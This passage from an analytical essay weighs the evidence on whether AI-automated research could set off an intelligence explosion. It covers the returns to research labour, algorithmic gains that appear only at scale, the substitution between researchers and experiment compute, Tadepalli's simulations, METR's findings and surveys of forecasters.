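The estimate of the actual gain, about 9% per point, comes from spreading the 4x uplift that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That is well below what acceleration requires if software improves threefold a year, but just enough if it improves tenfold. The 4x is very likely too high, and labour is only part of research effort, so the true average was probably lower. But the gain per point also seems to be rising, so an average over 16 points is a poor guide to the gain from the latest ones.

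The figure for research inputs may be out of date too. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research inputs now grow much faster than threefold a year, the same software progress implies lower returns.

### Gains that appear only in larger training runs

An explosion on fixed compute requires improvements that work at the scale a lab already has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated how much past progress was of this kind. An earlier study estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model of a given quality by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed known improvements from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Those improvements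 accounted for less than a factor of ten. From other studies, they estimated that improvements they didn't test add less than another factor of ten.

Experiments comparing different designs across a range of sizes revealed much of the missing progress. An older design called the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017 gives the transformer an advantage of about 77 times. A better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data also helped more at larger scales.

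On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The rest amounts to a factor of only about 2.6 over eleven years. Tadepalli converts a remainder of this size into growth of about 9% a year, and estimates that research labour grows about 2.4x a year. On these figures alone, the returns to research labour would be about 0.1, which would rule out an explosion on fixed compute.

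That reading of small experiments is too pessimistic. The largest models that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, so their results for larger runs are extrapolations. A lab whose compute stopped growing could also still do large training runs and would keep every algorithm that suits them. It might miss the next advance as important as the transformer, if that advance needs a training run nobody can yet afford.

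Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of training compute and the level of the algorithms. If both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Raising the level of the algorithms to 1,000 doesn't increase capability until training compute grows as well.

They also give a good reason why the problem may be smaller than history suggests. Labs have been scaling up compute, so they have looked for algorithms that work well at large scale. Labs had little reason to look for algorithms that needed far more compute than they had, and no way to test them. A lab with fixed compute would look for ways to make better use of the runs it could carry out, as academic labs already do to some extent. This is plausible, but nobody knows how fast a frontier lab would improve its software that way.

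Better data on the overall rate of progress won't show whether the gains depend on growing compute unless researchers measure progress separately at different scales. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the source of Chan and colleagues' four-and-a-half-month doubling time, assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale and leaves testing that assumption to later work. If some of the gains do depend on growing compute, the first doubling would take longer on fixed compute, and later ones might not speed up at all.

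### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

Research also needs compute for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and research compute from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a lab can easily substitute chips for people, it should buy many more chips per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. This method gave an elasticity of 2.58, which is high enough that a growing AI workforce could largely make up for a fixed number of chips.

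They then repeated the analysis counting experiments instead of chips. If a lab has to test ideas on models nearly as large as its best ones, each experiment needs more compute as those models grow. The elasticity was −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If it is zero, adding only researchers or only experiments would not speed up research.

The estimates conflict because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, while experiments near the frontier became more expensive. Over the same years, labs spent a growing share of their money on compute. They were switching to the cheaper input if they needed computing power, but if they needed frontier-sized experiments, they were paying more and more for something they couldn't replace with researchers.

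Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company and year. They also lacked data on research compute over time, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, which is a serious problem in a study of how labs respond to the price of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues report that Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. An error in the ratio would matter little if the ratio had stayed constant, but it may have changed a lot.

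Labs could produce much better evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The elasticity matters so much because it determines how *a* changes as the AI workforce grows. If it is above 1, extra labour becomes less dependent on chips. If it is below 1, each additional researcher adds less, and *a* falls towards zero. Whitfill and Wu show that runaway growth would then require ideas to get easier to find over time, and if they did, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

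Progress could still accelerate for a while before the shortage of chips stopped it. Suppose a starts at 0.55, as in Greenblatt's formula, with b at 0.3 and k at 1. Progress accelerates until a has fallen to 0.3:

| Elasticity | Growth in AI labour before acceleration ends | Peak pace of software progress, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.9x | 1.1x |
| 0.7 | 12x | 1.3x |
| 0.8 | 66x | 1.7x |
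| 0.9 | 12,000x | 3.1x |
| 1 | Acceleration doesn't end | No peak |

A bottleneck of this kind is hard to detect in advance because progress accelerates at first in every row of the table. Davidson thinks compute is more likely to cap the speedup at several times today's pace than to prevent one altogether. Under the table's assumptions, such a cap would require an elasticity only slightly below 1. Whitfill and Wu's data are far from good enough to distinguish an elasticity of 0.9 from 1.

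AI labour can also have diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR experiment from July in which an AI agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agent found cheap improvements at first, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending, while returns to spending on people fell much more slowly. The result comes from a single run on one task, but it suggests that buying more AI labour is not yet equivalent to hiring more researchers.

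### More AI researchers, or better ones?

If k is 1, enough mediocre researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model therefore separates improvements in efficiency, which is the amount of research that AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can perform, from improvements in capability, which is the share of tasks it can perform.

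An intelligence explosion requires both AI efficiency and AI capability to improve fast enough, because whichever improves too slowly eventually limits progress, however fast the other improves. If only efficiency improves, the lab has plenty of AI labour but must wait for people to do the tasks AI can't do. If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks, but the lab must spread the same amount of AI labour over them.

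To estimate capability, Tadepalli combines the growth of METR's time horizons with the lengths of 96 tasks that METR had people complete. On these data, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research people still have to do. Capability then has returns of 3.45, far above the required 1. At his central values, capability would become the obstacle only if the horizon's doubling time rose from 4.3 months to 15.

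The estimated returns for efficiency are 1.07, much closer to the threshold of 1. His most direct evidence is the price of running open models at a fixed score on a science test. Adjusted for better hardware, the price fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. Dividing the rate of decline by the growth rate of research labour gives returns from 0.5 to 2.2.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with varied inputs, and progress became self-sustaining in 49% of them. In another 37%, capability improved fast enough but efficiency didn't. He warns against treating the 49% as a probability, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. The simulations are more useful for comparing sources of uncertainty. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning the growth rate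 of time horizons would remove almost none. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

This is good evidence that faster growth in time horizons does little to make an explosion more likely, but only if METR's tasks resemble research. Naam's comparison of company data suggests that the horizon on real research projects might grow far more slowly than on METR's tasks. If so, limited capability could still prevent an explosion. The model also leaves out experiment compute.

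AI with better research taste could also ease a shortage of experiment compute, especially if taste keeps doubling every 4.6 ECI points, the rate Jaffe and Sherburn found on TasteVal. Tadepalli's model treats superhuman taste only as greater efficiency, so it leaves out the possibility that this taste alone could drive an intelligence explosion.

AI's uneven abilities could also make an acceleration temporary. Cunningham and colleagues consider a training process with two necessary parts, where the total compute is the sum of what each part uses and AI can improve only one. If each part uses half the compute, even a perfect solution to one only halves the total. They expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making models run faster, and less with designing new architectures. Progress could speed up for a while and then slow again, unless AI also got better at the harder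 part.

### What METR's findings changed

In November, METR's estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic led Davidson to update strongly towards earlier automation but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. He divided the feedback loop into three links: from a higher ECI to more research labour, from labour to total research effort, and from effort back to a higher ECI.

His view changed most on how much extra labour a higher ECI provides. ECI scores had risen by only about two years' worth of progress, and he would have expected so much extra labour to require a much larger rise. This is evidence for a higher k, provided that AI caused most of the speedup.

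Davidson changed his mind much less about whether extra labour can keep raising research effort. Progress sped up even though training compute grew no faster than before, which counts against the view that labour barely helps unless compute accelerates too. He first wrote on 12 November that the finding ruled this view out, but softened the claim six days later. The softer claim is easier to defend, since Tadepalli argues that Anthropic probably added experiment compute as well. Compute also kept growing throughout the period METR studied, so the finding doesn't establish what would happen if it stopped. And if much software progress depends on scale, a lab with fixed compute might miss algorithms that emerge only in larger runs.

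Davidson also became slightly more optimistic about the link from effort to capability, because METR thinks factors other than AI made progress faster in late 2025. People who doubt that AI caused the acceleration should update more on this link, unless hiring or experiment compute sped up enough to explain the faster progress.

Overall, he thinks it "could still go either way" and is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project. In the first version, he added that automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even if progress didn't keep accelerating.

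### What forecasters said in 2025

In a 2025 pilot study, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding records at forecasting in general) about acceleration in AI progress and its effects. The participants estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

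The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When both groups imagined that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, so that result would have removed most of their disagreement. Scores above the human level on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, would have given them little new information, because many already expected AI to reach that level by 2027.

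Even assuming AI could do month-long research projects, both groups gave a tripling only about a one-in-five chance. They evidently thought AI could be good at research without making progress much faster. When they instead assumed that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers, the expert group thought a tripling more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

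The superforecasters and experts disagreed most about the effects on society. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of global energy consumption within a year. The superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% for every event, while the experts' was above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but didn't close the gap. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and expected it to change energy use enormously. The superforecasters were divided on whether it implied AGI, and they expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the effects.

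With 18 participants, these medians are only suggestive, and some participants seem to have interpreted the definitions differently. The question they were asked also differs slightly from whether a × k > b. Effective compute includes chips, so faster spending could in principle produce a tripling without any feedback from AI. However, both groups thought a large acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, and they expected improvements made after pretraining to speed up most.

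### Ranking the disagreements

No existing model includes all the disputed quantities, so ranking them takes some judgement. This is a reasonable order by how much each could change whether an explosion follows:

| Disagreement | What could change |
|---|---|
| 1. Whether AI labour can substitute for experiment compute | A low elasticity ends the acceleration early, even if returns to research are high |
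| 2. How much software progress is possible without larger training runs | Returns could be anywhere from about 0.1 to well above 1 |
| 3. How quickly ideas get harder to find | Central estimates run from 0.83 to 1.89, on both sides of the threshold |
| 4. How much better AI researchers get, as well as more numerous | Better taste could make up for limited compute, but nobody has measured it in frontier research |
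| 5. How fast time horizons and task shares grow | Very little, unless progress on real research is several times slower than on METR's tasks |

Experiment compute comes first because a shortage of it can prevent an explosion whatever the other values are. High returns to research don't help if nobody can test the ideas. The order of the next two, scale and returns to research, is less certain. They overlap because an estimate of returns from years of growing compute already includes gains that depended on scale. Scale comes second here because, in Tadepalli's simulations, the rate of efficiency progress matters about four times as much as the growth of research inputs, the other half of the returns calculation.

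The disagreement in the last row becomes the most important one when forecasting the date of automation. A lab could settle it by testing its models on more of its own work, but to settle the first two disagreements, it would have to vary experiment compute and training scale separately.
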